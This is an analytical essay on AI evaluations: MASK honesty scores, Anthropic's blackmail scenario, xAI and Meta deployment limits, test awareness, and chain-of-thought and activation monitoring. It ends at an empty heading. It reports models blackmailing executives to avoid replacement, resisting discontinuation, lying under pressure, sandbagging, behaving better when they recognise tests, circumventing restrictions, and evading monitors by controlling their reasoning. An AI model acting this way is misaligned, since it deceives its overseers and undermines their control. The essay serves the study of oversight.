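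*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests honesty by comparing what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. Many other supposed tests of honesty count correct answers to factual questions, so a model that knows more looks more honest.

Whether models have beliefs is controversial, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. Each example in MASK concerns a proposition with a gap in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". The test has three steps:

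1. Testers ask neutral questions to establish the model's belief, B. They put the same question three times and, if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
2. Testers give the model a "pressure prompt", written by a person to make a false answer tempting. It might, for instance, ask the model to write publicity for an organisation that would prefer a different figure.
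3. Another language model reads the response and extracts the value that it asserts, S. A program then compares S with B.

If S ≠ B, the response is a lie. If S = B, it is honest. If the response is too vague to assert any value, or the model had no belief to begin with, the example counts as an evasion. Over N prompts,

P(Lie) = (number of prompts where S ≠ B) / N

honesty score = 1 − P(Lie) = P(Honest) + P(Evade).

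The true poverty rate matters only for a separate accuracy score, which compares B with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 20% and still says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

Some evidence suggests that the method detects lies. Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its answers matched the test's results in 83.6% of cases. They also checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result in 86.4%. An error rate of about one in seven is tolerable for ranking models, but it is a problem if a release depends on a difference of a few points.

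### What a good MASK score leaves open

Evasions raise the honesty score. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of responses across models. The effect is largest for small models. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of prompts, while the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%. Llama lied less mostly because it lacked the knowledge to lie, and it was explicitly honest on only 13.9% of prompts, compared with 47.6% for Claude.

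A model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score on the MASK benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark*, a LessWrong post announcing the test, includes a reply defending this choice because an evasive model hasn't stated a falsehood. That is reasonable, but according to the same reply, lies of omission also count as evasion, although they manipulate what the user believes. This is a serious gap for detecting misalignment, because a model could often hide something by leaving it out.

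MASK also tests lies told under pressure from the user or the company deploying the model. Some prompts openly ask the model to take a position it believes is false, and a model that does so may be too obedient rather than deceptive. A scheming model would lie for its own reasons and may have no reason to lie about the poverty rate, so a good score is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. A bad score is more informative, since it shows that the model is easily pressured into saying things it believes are false.

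### An AI agent with a motive for blackmail

The agentic-misalignment test comes closer to the behaviour that worries people about misaligned models. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic. It also has three steps:

1. Testers give the model a goal and a job, such as handling email at a fictional company, and let it send messages without approval.
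2. They create a conflict. The emails reveal that the company plans to replace the model, or that its aims now differ from the model's. The emails also offer a way to resist, such as evidence that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.
3. They run the scenario many times and count the runs in which the model does something harmful, such as blackmailing the executive.

The score is the share of runs that are harmful. For comparison, the testers also run versions with no conflict. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

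Here the model harms its employer to achieve its goal or preserve itself, so the result bears more directly on loss of control than a MASK score does. However, the researchers deliberately removed the harmless options, and they knew of no such case in real use. A high rate shows that the model will harm its employer when pushed far enough, but not how often that would happen in real work.

It can also be unclear why a model acted as it did. In a 2026 follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists this question among those an investigator has to settle, since a model that appears to act against its employer may have made an ordinary mistake.

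### How much lying the limits allow

The August version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition of deployment. xAI's later card for Grok 4.1 defines deception as the rate at which a model lies, so the dishonesty rate is presumably P(Lie). If so, a model could lie on up to 499 of every 1,000 pressure prompts and still meet the condition.

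Meta gives "at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment" as examples of its criteria. It doesn't specify whether the MASK figure is the honesty score or the share of explicitly honest answers. Under the first reading, a model could meet the criterion while telling up to 600 lies per 1,000 prompts. Under the second, the 600 would include evasions, and at Scale Labs' usual rate of evasion only about 250 to 350 would be lies.

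Meta's MASK score is much more likely to be the honesty score than the share of explicitly honest answers. Meta reports 89.1 for Muse Spark, which could be the share of explicitly honest answers only if the model evaded or lacked a belief on fewer than 11% of prompts, far below the range on the leaderboard. If it is the honesty score, Meta's MASK limit allows about 100 more lies per 1,000 prompts than xAI's did. Meta's other limit allows 500 harmful runs per 1,000 in the agentic-misalignment test.

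These limits exclude few models. Of the models whose full results Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, only Grok 2 (63.0% lies) would have exceeded Meta's limit, and only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 (53.5%) would have exceeded xAI's. xAI's August limit on answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry was 1 in 20, a tenth of its limit on lying.

In the companies' defence, a model that lies on half of the pressure prompts would lie far less often in ordinary conversation, because people wrote the prompts to make models lie and tested them on several models as they wrote. But neither company explains why it chose its limit, or how a score just inside that limit would reduce the risk of losing control.

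Running each prompt only once also makes a model look more honest than it is. Ren and colleagues repeated each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, which would have moved it from within xAI's limit to over it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. If Claude had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, ten runs would have produced at least one lie on about 95% of them (1 − 0.734^10). Its lies must be concentrated in certain kinds of situation, and an average over all prompts doesn't show which ones.

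Meta's limits apply only after a model reaches one of the capability checkpoints, so a weaker model could lie on every prompt without exceeding them. Meta also calls the limits illustrative and says that propensity results will inform a "holistic assessment", so a model that exceeded them could presumably still get a favourable rating if Meta found the other evidence reassuring.

### Grok Code Fast 1

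xAI's limit was a firmer commitment on paper, but the company exceeded it almost immediately. The week after it published the August framework, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, quotes the model card's dishonesty rate of 71.9%. That is 719 lies per 1,000 prompts, 220 more than the framework allowed, and a higher rate than Ren and colleagues had found in any model.

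xAI gave two reasons for thinking the release safe. One was that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4 and therefore posed a low risk overall. The other was that xAI didn't expect many people to use it as a general-purpose assistant, so the MASK results did not "currently pose serious concerns".

The LessWrong post calls the 50% threshold "comically bad" and objects that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule. It also questions what kind of loss-of-control threat modelling would leave out agentic coding.

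xAI's first reason might be a good one, since a weak model can do less damage whatever its tendencies. But the framework made no exception for weak models. Meta wrote such an exception into its own limits, and xAI could have done the same.

The second reason is a fair criticism of MASK, but it does not justify calling the risk low. Drafting a misleading press statement has little to do with fixing a program, so the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves as a coding agent. However, xAI had itself chosen MASK as its measure of dishonesty for loss of control. Dishonesty is also more worrying in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because the agent can change software and then give a false account of what it did. If MASK was the wrong test for dishonesty in a coding agent, xAI needed a better one before it could call the risk low.

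### Where the scores stand now

xAI went on using MASK. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the company reports that training the model to be honest reduced its deception. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, still has loss of control as one of its two main headings and refers to a 2025 version of the framework.

The limit probably lasted until the June 2026 rewrite. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) promises only "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control.

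xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, tests its newest models on a version of the MASK test called "MASK-Rectified". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both list the test under "Behaviors", beside sycophancy, and the Grok 4.6 card no longer has a heading for loss of control. SpaceXAI corrected the MASK result for Grok 4.6 five days after publishing the card. Results on the revised test may not be comparable with the old limit, which the company has not replaced.

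Meta's scores for Muse Spark and three competitors show how differently the two tests can rank the same models:

| Model | MASK honesty score | Lies per 1,000 prompts | Agentic-misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3 | 97 | 0.0 |
| Muse Spark | 89.1 | 109 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 166 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 559 | 51.4 |
| Meta's example limit | at least 40 | at most 600 | at most 50 |

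Muse Spark is nearly the most honest of the four and nearly the worst on agentic misalignment. Meta reports that the model showed some self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, and considers this within acceptable limits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, so the industry could do better than Meta's 50% limit. Meta published its limits the day before it launched Muse Spark and may already have known the model's score.

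The version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents scored lower on MASK. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives it a score of 82.5, or 175 lies per 1,000 prompts. Some of the difference could be noise, but Claude Opus 4.6's score differed by only one point between the two reports.

### When a model recognises the test

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Ren and colleagues tried to protect MASK by rejecting prompts written by language models, because names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" reveal that a prompt is a test. But they also published 1,000 of their examples, and newer models may have been trained on them.

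The agentic-misalignment study gave an early sign of how much a model's behaviour may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since something else about a run could have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail.

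Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action before it acted. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But they also showed that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly, and that not recognising it made them more likely to. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the tests more often.

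They also found that awareness of being tested can grow without any training against scheming. In one reinforcement learning run aimed at improving a model's abilities, the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. This is one run, and the measure misses any awareness that the model didn't write down. The result is still troubling because it suggests that ordinary capability training can make tests of models' tendencies less reliable.

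A model's measured rate of misbehaviour can fall just because it recognises the test more often. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognise the test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises the test in a fraction a of runs. The developer then measures a rate of r(1 − a). If r is 50% and a rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls from 49% to about 40%, even though the model's behaviour outside the test is the same.

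Muse Spark scored 47.7 on the agentic-misalignment test, 2.3 points below Meta's limit of 50. On the same assumptions, if it had recognised the test in 5% of runs, its true rate would be slightly above 50%. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, but with so small a margin, Meta needs good evidence that the model rarely recognises the test.

Meta can't offer much reassurance about Muse Spark. Apollo recorded its highest level of evaluation awareness in this model, and Meta reports that the model often mentions being tested when run on public benchmarks. Meta found almost no such remarks in its internal tests of dangerous capabilities, but a "non-negligible" number in some alignment evaluations. It found no widespread effect on the model's behaviour. Such remarks are therefore more common in the tests of tendencies, whose results a model could also most easily improve by behaving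 better than usual.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well, though. Meta measured how well models recognise evaluations when prompted to, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4, about twice as much as Muse Spark (42.9) or GPT-5.4 (43.8). Gemini also had by far the worst MASK score and the worst agentic-misalignment score. A model may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, or recognising a test may not change its behaviour.

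A common precaution is to exclude runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. Anthropic mostly did this when it chose case studies for its 2026 follow-up, but warned that it was "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Meta's comparison of aware and unaware runs has the same weakness, because runs in which the model noticed the test but didn't write so count as unaware, which makes unaware behaviour look better than it is.

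### What interpretability could add

Researchers could look in a model's activations for unspoken awareness that it is being tested. They could train a probe to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts, run it during a behavioural test, and report the results separately for the runs where it detects this awareness. The main difficulty is that test prompts and real prompts also differ in length, style and subject, so the probe might learn those differences instead.

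A more ambitious approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it believed it was under evaluation. They then made a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. When they applied the vector, the trained model behaved as it did in ordinary use, even if the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

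This is encouraging because the vector came from a model that hadn't yet learned the behaviour, so the researchers didn't need examples of what they were trying to expose. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what the model would do when it thought nobody was testing it. With a new frontier model, a developer wouldn't know whether steering had removed all of the model's awareness of being tested. If misbehaviour rose, the steering might have damaged the model. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help to check for this, since they should cause a similar rise if damage alone was responsible.

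Interpretability could also make a model more honest, though the evidence for this is weaker. Ren and colleagues made a steering vector from a model's activations under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, then trained small additions to the weights that moved the activations in the honest direction. This raised the honesty score of Llama 2 13B by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 8.8 from adding an instruction to be honest. For the 7B version, the instruction worked better, raising the score by 12.2 points compared with 6.6. Neither method eliminated lying, and the models were small and old.

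*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also uses MASK to test another form of steering. But MASK can only show whether steering changes what a model says under pressure, so a model that recognises the test could make the method look better than it is.

Detecting lies directly would avoid part of that problem, but researchers haven't settled on the best way to do it. In July 2026, 19 teams of interpretability and safety researchers spent a month competing to build the best lie detector. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, by one of the teams, points out that scientific work on deception needs models open enough to study, whereas the reports of deceptive behaviour come from the leading companies. Meta and xAI could run these experiments because they have full access to their own models, but neither company's framework calls for this.

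## Monitoring what models write and do

Behavioural tests are of limited use if a model acts differently once people are using it. Developers can reduce this problem by monitoring the model during real work. Many models reason in writing, so the monitor can read their reasoning as well as their actions. This may reveal a model's intentions without anyone studying its activations, which makes it the closest substitute for interpretability that developers already use on a large scale.

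### What a monitor reads and who responds

The usual set-up needs two models. An agent does the work, and a monitor, typically another language model, gets a record of the work and instructions about what to look for. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, the company compares three kinds of monitor:

- a chain-of-thought-only monitor reads the agent's inputs and its written reasoning;
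- an action-only monitor reads the inputs, the agent's tool calls and their results, and its answers;
- a full-context monitor reads all of these.

An action-only monitor can catch obvious harm, such as a deleted database, because the damage is visible regardless of the agent's reasoning. It works poorly when a harmful act resembles an honest one. A model that fails a test on purpose may give the same wrong answers as one that doesn't know the material, and only its reasoning might reveal the difference.

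In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong post by one of its researchers, a full-context monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of this traffic, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents trying to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet and inject instructions into their users' prompts. It found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) adds that the monitor ran after each session ended, so it could help people respond to harm but couldn't prevent it.

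*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, and many came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. The low rate is reassuring only if the monitor rarely misses anything. OpenAI compared the alerts with employees' independent reports and found that the monitor had flagged everything they reported. A commenter on the LessWrong post called this a low bar, because employees are unlikely to notice an attack designed to avoid detection.

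The researcher replied that OpenAI's models seemed very monitorable and unable to control their chains of thought, so a monitor should catch them planning such an attack. This argument was reasonable in March, but Astra later undermined it. Another commenter objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, and that a scheming model might not report what it found. OpenAI's partial answer is that several monitors, including older models, check each session.

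### OpenAI's monitors also read activations

On 18 August OpenAI announced a stricter system. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they detect a possible problem, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
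3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI describes this system under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) accordingly calls it "token-level chain-of-thought monitoring". A reader who took the name literally would miss that the first stage is an interpretability-like tool that doesn't read text.

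OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the agent inference it monitors. This raises the question of whether reading text takes less compute than reading activations.

Monitoring what models write and do takes less work to set up than monitoring their activations. A developer needs only a capable language model and written instructions, and can reuse both for the next agent. Activation classifiers need labelled examples, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

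A simple probe takes little compute to run. The agent has already computed its activations to produce its output, so the probe only has to multiply a few thousand of those numbers by fixed weights and add up the results. A monitor that reads text must do a language model's full computation for every token. This difference is probably why OpenAI runs classifiers on everything and uses investigators, which take more compute, only for suspicious cases.

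The investigators never see what the classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 90% of misbehaviour and the investigators recognise 95% of what reaches them, the whole system catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Better investigators could raise this to 90% at most. OpenAI gave no detection rate for the classifiers in August, so outsiders can't tell how much the system misses.

For customers, OpenAI uses activations more narrowly. Its misalignment monitor for Astra reads the chain of thought, the actions and the conversation, and can automatically pause or end a session. In some products the user may then review what happened and resume. For certain kinds of API request, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent. The activation classifiers OpenAI describes for customers guard against misuse, such as questions about weapons. When they detect possibly harmful content, the system pauses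 the answer until a separate check finishes.

### What the written reasoning has to be like

A monitor that reads text depends on the agent writing down its real reasons, though the written reasoning doesn't have to be complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. The written reasoning is no longer fully faithful to the computation, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. This is a good answer to critics who show that chains of thought are incomplete, but it doesn't help when the model leaves out a plan to deceive, because the monitor has no other way of knowing about the plan.

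OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be honest. Training doesn't punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so the model has no incentive to censor itself. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text should contain steps the model uses. The second reason applies only to tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

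The first reason holds only if developers hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score the model's work in training. The newsletter *AISN 50 AI Action Plan Responses* summarises OpenAI research from 2025 that shows why. Weaker models could reliably detect cheating by stronger ones from their chains of thought, but when the researchers trained away the signs of cheating, the stronger models learned to conceal it.

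OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought directly, but in 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model behind its March monitor. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The episode suggests that a promise not to grade reasoning is much more useful if the developer also checks whether it has kept it.

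Training can distort a model's reasoning even if no grader reads it. OpenAI acknowledges that length limits reward a model for writing less, as Meta's penalty on reasoning tokens did. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in poorly scored answers.

A developer could still build a safety case on written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that the developer first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't use its chain of thought, and then show that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. This is a better standard than asking whether reasoning is honest in general, because a developer can test both parts.

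### How researchers measure monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 environments, of three types:

- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- In process evaluations, they choose problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took.
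- In outcome-property evaluations, they test whether the monitor can predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task.

The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero. The score treats misses and false alarms alike, which is sensible for comparing models but tells a company less about how a deployed monitor will perform. With ten million sessions to check, a monitor that clears 99% of innocent ones would still raise about 100,000 false alarms.

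Intervention evaluations need a correction, because the agent might have given the same answer without the hint. Let p₀ be the rate of that answer without the hint and p₁ the rate with it. The share of answers that researchers can attribute to the hint is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the hint raises the rate from 20% to 80%, R is 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the monitor's detection rate by R and caps the score at 1. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in 60% of these answers therefore scores 0.8.

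Chance can also make a hint appear to have an effect. Researchers sample 30 responses with the hint and 30 without, and a useless hint will seem to work on roughly half of the problems. The monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 responses in each set to decide whether the hint had an effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor. They applied this method to a sandbagging test in which monitorability had seemed to collapse during training, and found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left too little to measure. OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra, which makes the later decline harder to dismiss as noise.

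In the December study, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read chains of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions in almost every setting, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, but OpenAI warned that much larger runs might.

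OpenAI also found that a small model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The small model needs more computing power and is slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This gives a developer a practical way to improve safety if it is willing to use a slower or slightly weaker model.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to rate the legibility of a chain of thought (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and its coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models scored highly. The method is convenient because it works on any existing transcript, but Emmons and colleagues stress that it can't replace tests of deliberately evasive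 models. A justification that is fluent and complete but false could presumably score well.

Other developers can now use OpenAI's tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the public versions to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, which was chosen partly because its full chain of thought is visible. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for many commercial models, because users see only summaries of the chain of thought.

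### Astra became harder to monitor

In its 3 September system card for Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found several changes that could make evasion easier.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its chain of thought, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
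| Follows instructions about its chain of thought (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors caught by a chain-of-thought-only monitor when testers tell the model to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on request. The tests ask for harmless things, such as writing only in lower case, but a model that can do this might also be able to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. Controllability changed quickly. In March, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that 13 reasoning models had mostly failed at such tasks. Still, controllability is an imperfect warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared it with monitorability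 across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and evaluation.

The third row may matter more. Without writing anything, Astra can solve problems that Sol would have had to work through in text. This weakens the first part of the proposed safety case. AISI cautions that the result may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

The fourth row comes from a test in which OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous topics, and both cut their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". With detection this unreliable, a developer also can't put a useful upper bound on a sandbagging model's ability. If a model gets 450 of 1,000 questions right and a monitor flags 100 of its errors as deliberate, a detection rate of 11% implies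 about 900 deliberate errors, more than the 550 the model made. All of its errors could then be deliberate, so the upper bound on its accuracy is 100%.

OpenAI gives three reasons for thinking the problem is limited. One is that much of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and the gap with Sol narrows when Astra writes more. But in two of the test environments, one of them about destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote long chains of thought.

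OpenAI's second reason is that the most striking failures occurred when testers told Astra to evade the monitor. In one test, however, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A full-context monitor still caught every attack, which is a strong argument for reading actions as well as the chain of thought.

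The third reason is that Astra doesn't seem able to hide long reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it could solve only by writing at least 1,000 tokens, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A full-context monitor always detected this. The result supports the second part of the safety case, although *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning. The result will also apply to fewer tasks if Astra's successors can do more without writing out their reasoning.

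The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, had Astra and Sol each produce the final turn, and used a monitor to label misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. If the monitor were less than half as likely to notice misbehaviour by Astra, the two models could be equally badly behaved. OpenAI has other evidence that doesn't depend on reading Astra's reasoning. In a test that offered a forbidden shortcut on very hard cyber tasks, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra is therefore probably better behaved, but the 53% fall in serious flags is a poor estimate of how much better.

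OpenAI hasn't established what caused the rise in controllability. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture changes weren't the cause. The architecture had attracted attention because Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes each token through the same layers several times and so does more computation between written words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

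OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. It also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit. It named activation monitoring as one possible replacement, along with "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct. This is probably the strongest argument OpenAI has made for relying on interpretability, and it arose from a weakness in the method the company had preferred. In December 2025 OpenAI had called the two approaches complementary.

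The LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. That seems too confident, since the trend includes only one sharp drop and full-context monitors still catch most attacks. But OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would make it significantly less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

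### Monitoring at Meta and xAI

Meta's best-known use of chain-of-thought monitoring is in LlamaFirewall, its open-source set of guardrails for AI agents. LlamaFirewall includes an auditor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of prompt injection, and Meta's framework uses chains of thought for the same purpose. It is safer to assume honest reasoning when looking for prompt injection, because the adversary is an outsider and the model usually has no reason to conceal what it is doing. A clean result from the auditor would be much weaker evidence that the model had no harmful aims of its own.

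xAI's framework makes no claim about monitorability that outsiders could test.

### Logs, human approval and restricted access

Developers also use safeguards that don't depend on what a model writes about its reasons. The simplest are action logs, which action-only monitors read. Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from actions alone, but this was partly because Astra hid its misconduct less skilfully, and developers can't rely on that in the next model.

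Requiring human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user first. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. But a misaligned model could ignore the policy. Software that blocks an action until someone approves it is a better safeguard, as long as the approver reads and understands the request.

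Access restrictions can apply to users or to the model. OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive biological and cyber abilities for vetted users. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% in the version for approved defenders. Restricting users protects against misuse but does little about a model with aims of its own.

To counter that threat, developers restrict what the model can reach by using sandboxes, isolated networks and narrow permissions. OpenAI now designs its research networks so that one compromised workload can't open a route to the internet by itself. Unlike monitoring, these restrictions work whether or not the model's reasoning is honest. But in 2026 several AI companies disclosed incidents in which models gained access to outside systems during testing, so developers need evidence that their containment works.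 Containment also becomes harder to maintain as models become more useful, since an agent that helps write OpenAI's code needs access to that code.

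## Interpretability in the companies' research and release reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions interpretability only among its example safeguards, but OpenAI's researchers published two substantial papers on it in 2025. One traces a kind of misalignment to its source inside a model, and the other is about building models whose workings people can follow. If a release decision ever relied on such work, the evidence should be in the reports published with new models.

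### A bad character inside GPT-4o

Researchers had already found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice they had generated in any of eight other areas, such as health and personal finance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect.

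To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activations at one layer and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. For any one token nearly every f is zero, so people can inspect the few that aren't. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, and it had 2.1 million features. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

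1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and measured how much the average activity of each feature had risen.
2. They kept 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering the other way reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
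4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers think a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training data, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including the rest of their behaviour. This explanation is plausible, and the steering in step 3 supports it with more than a correlation.

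### An early warning, with limits

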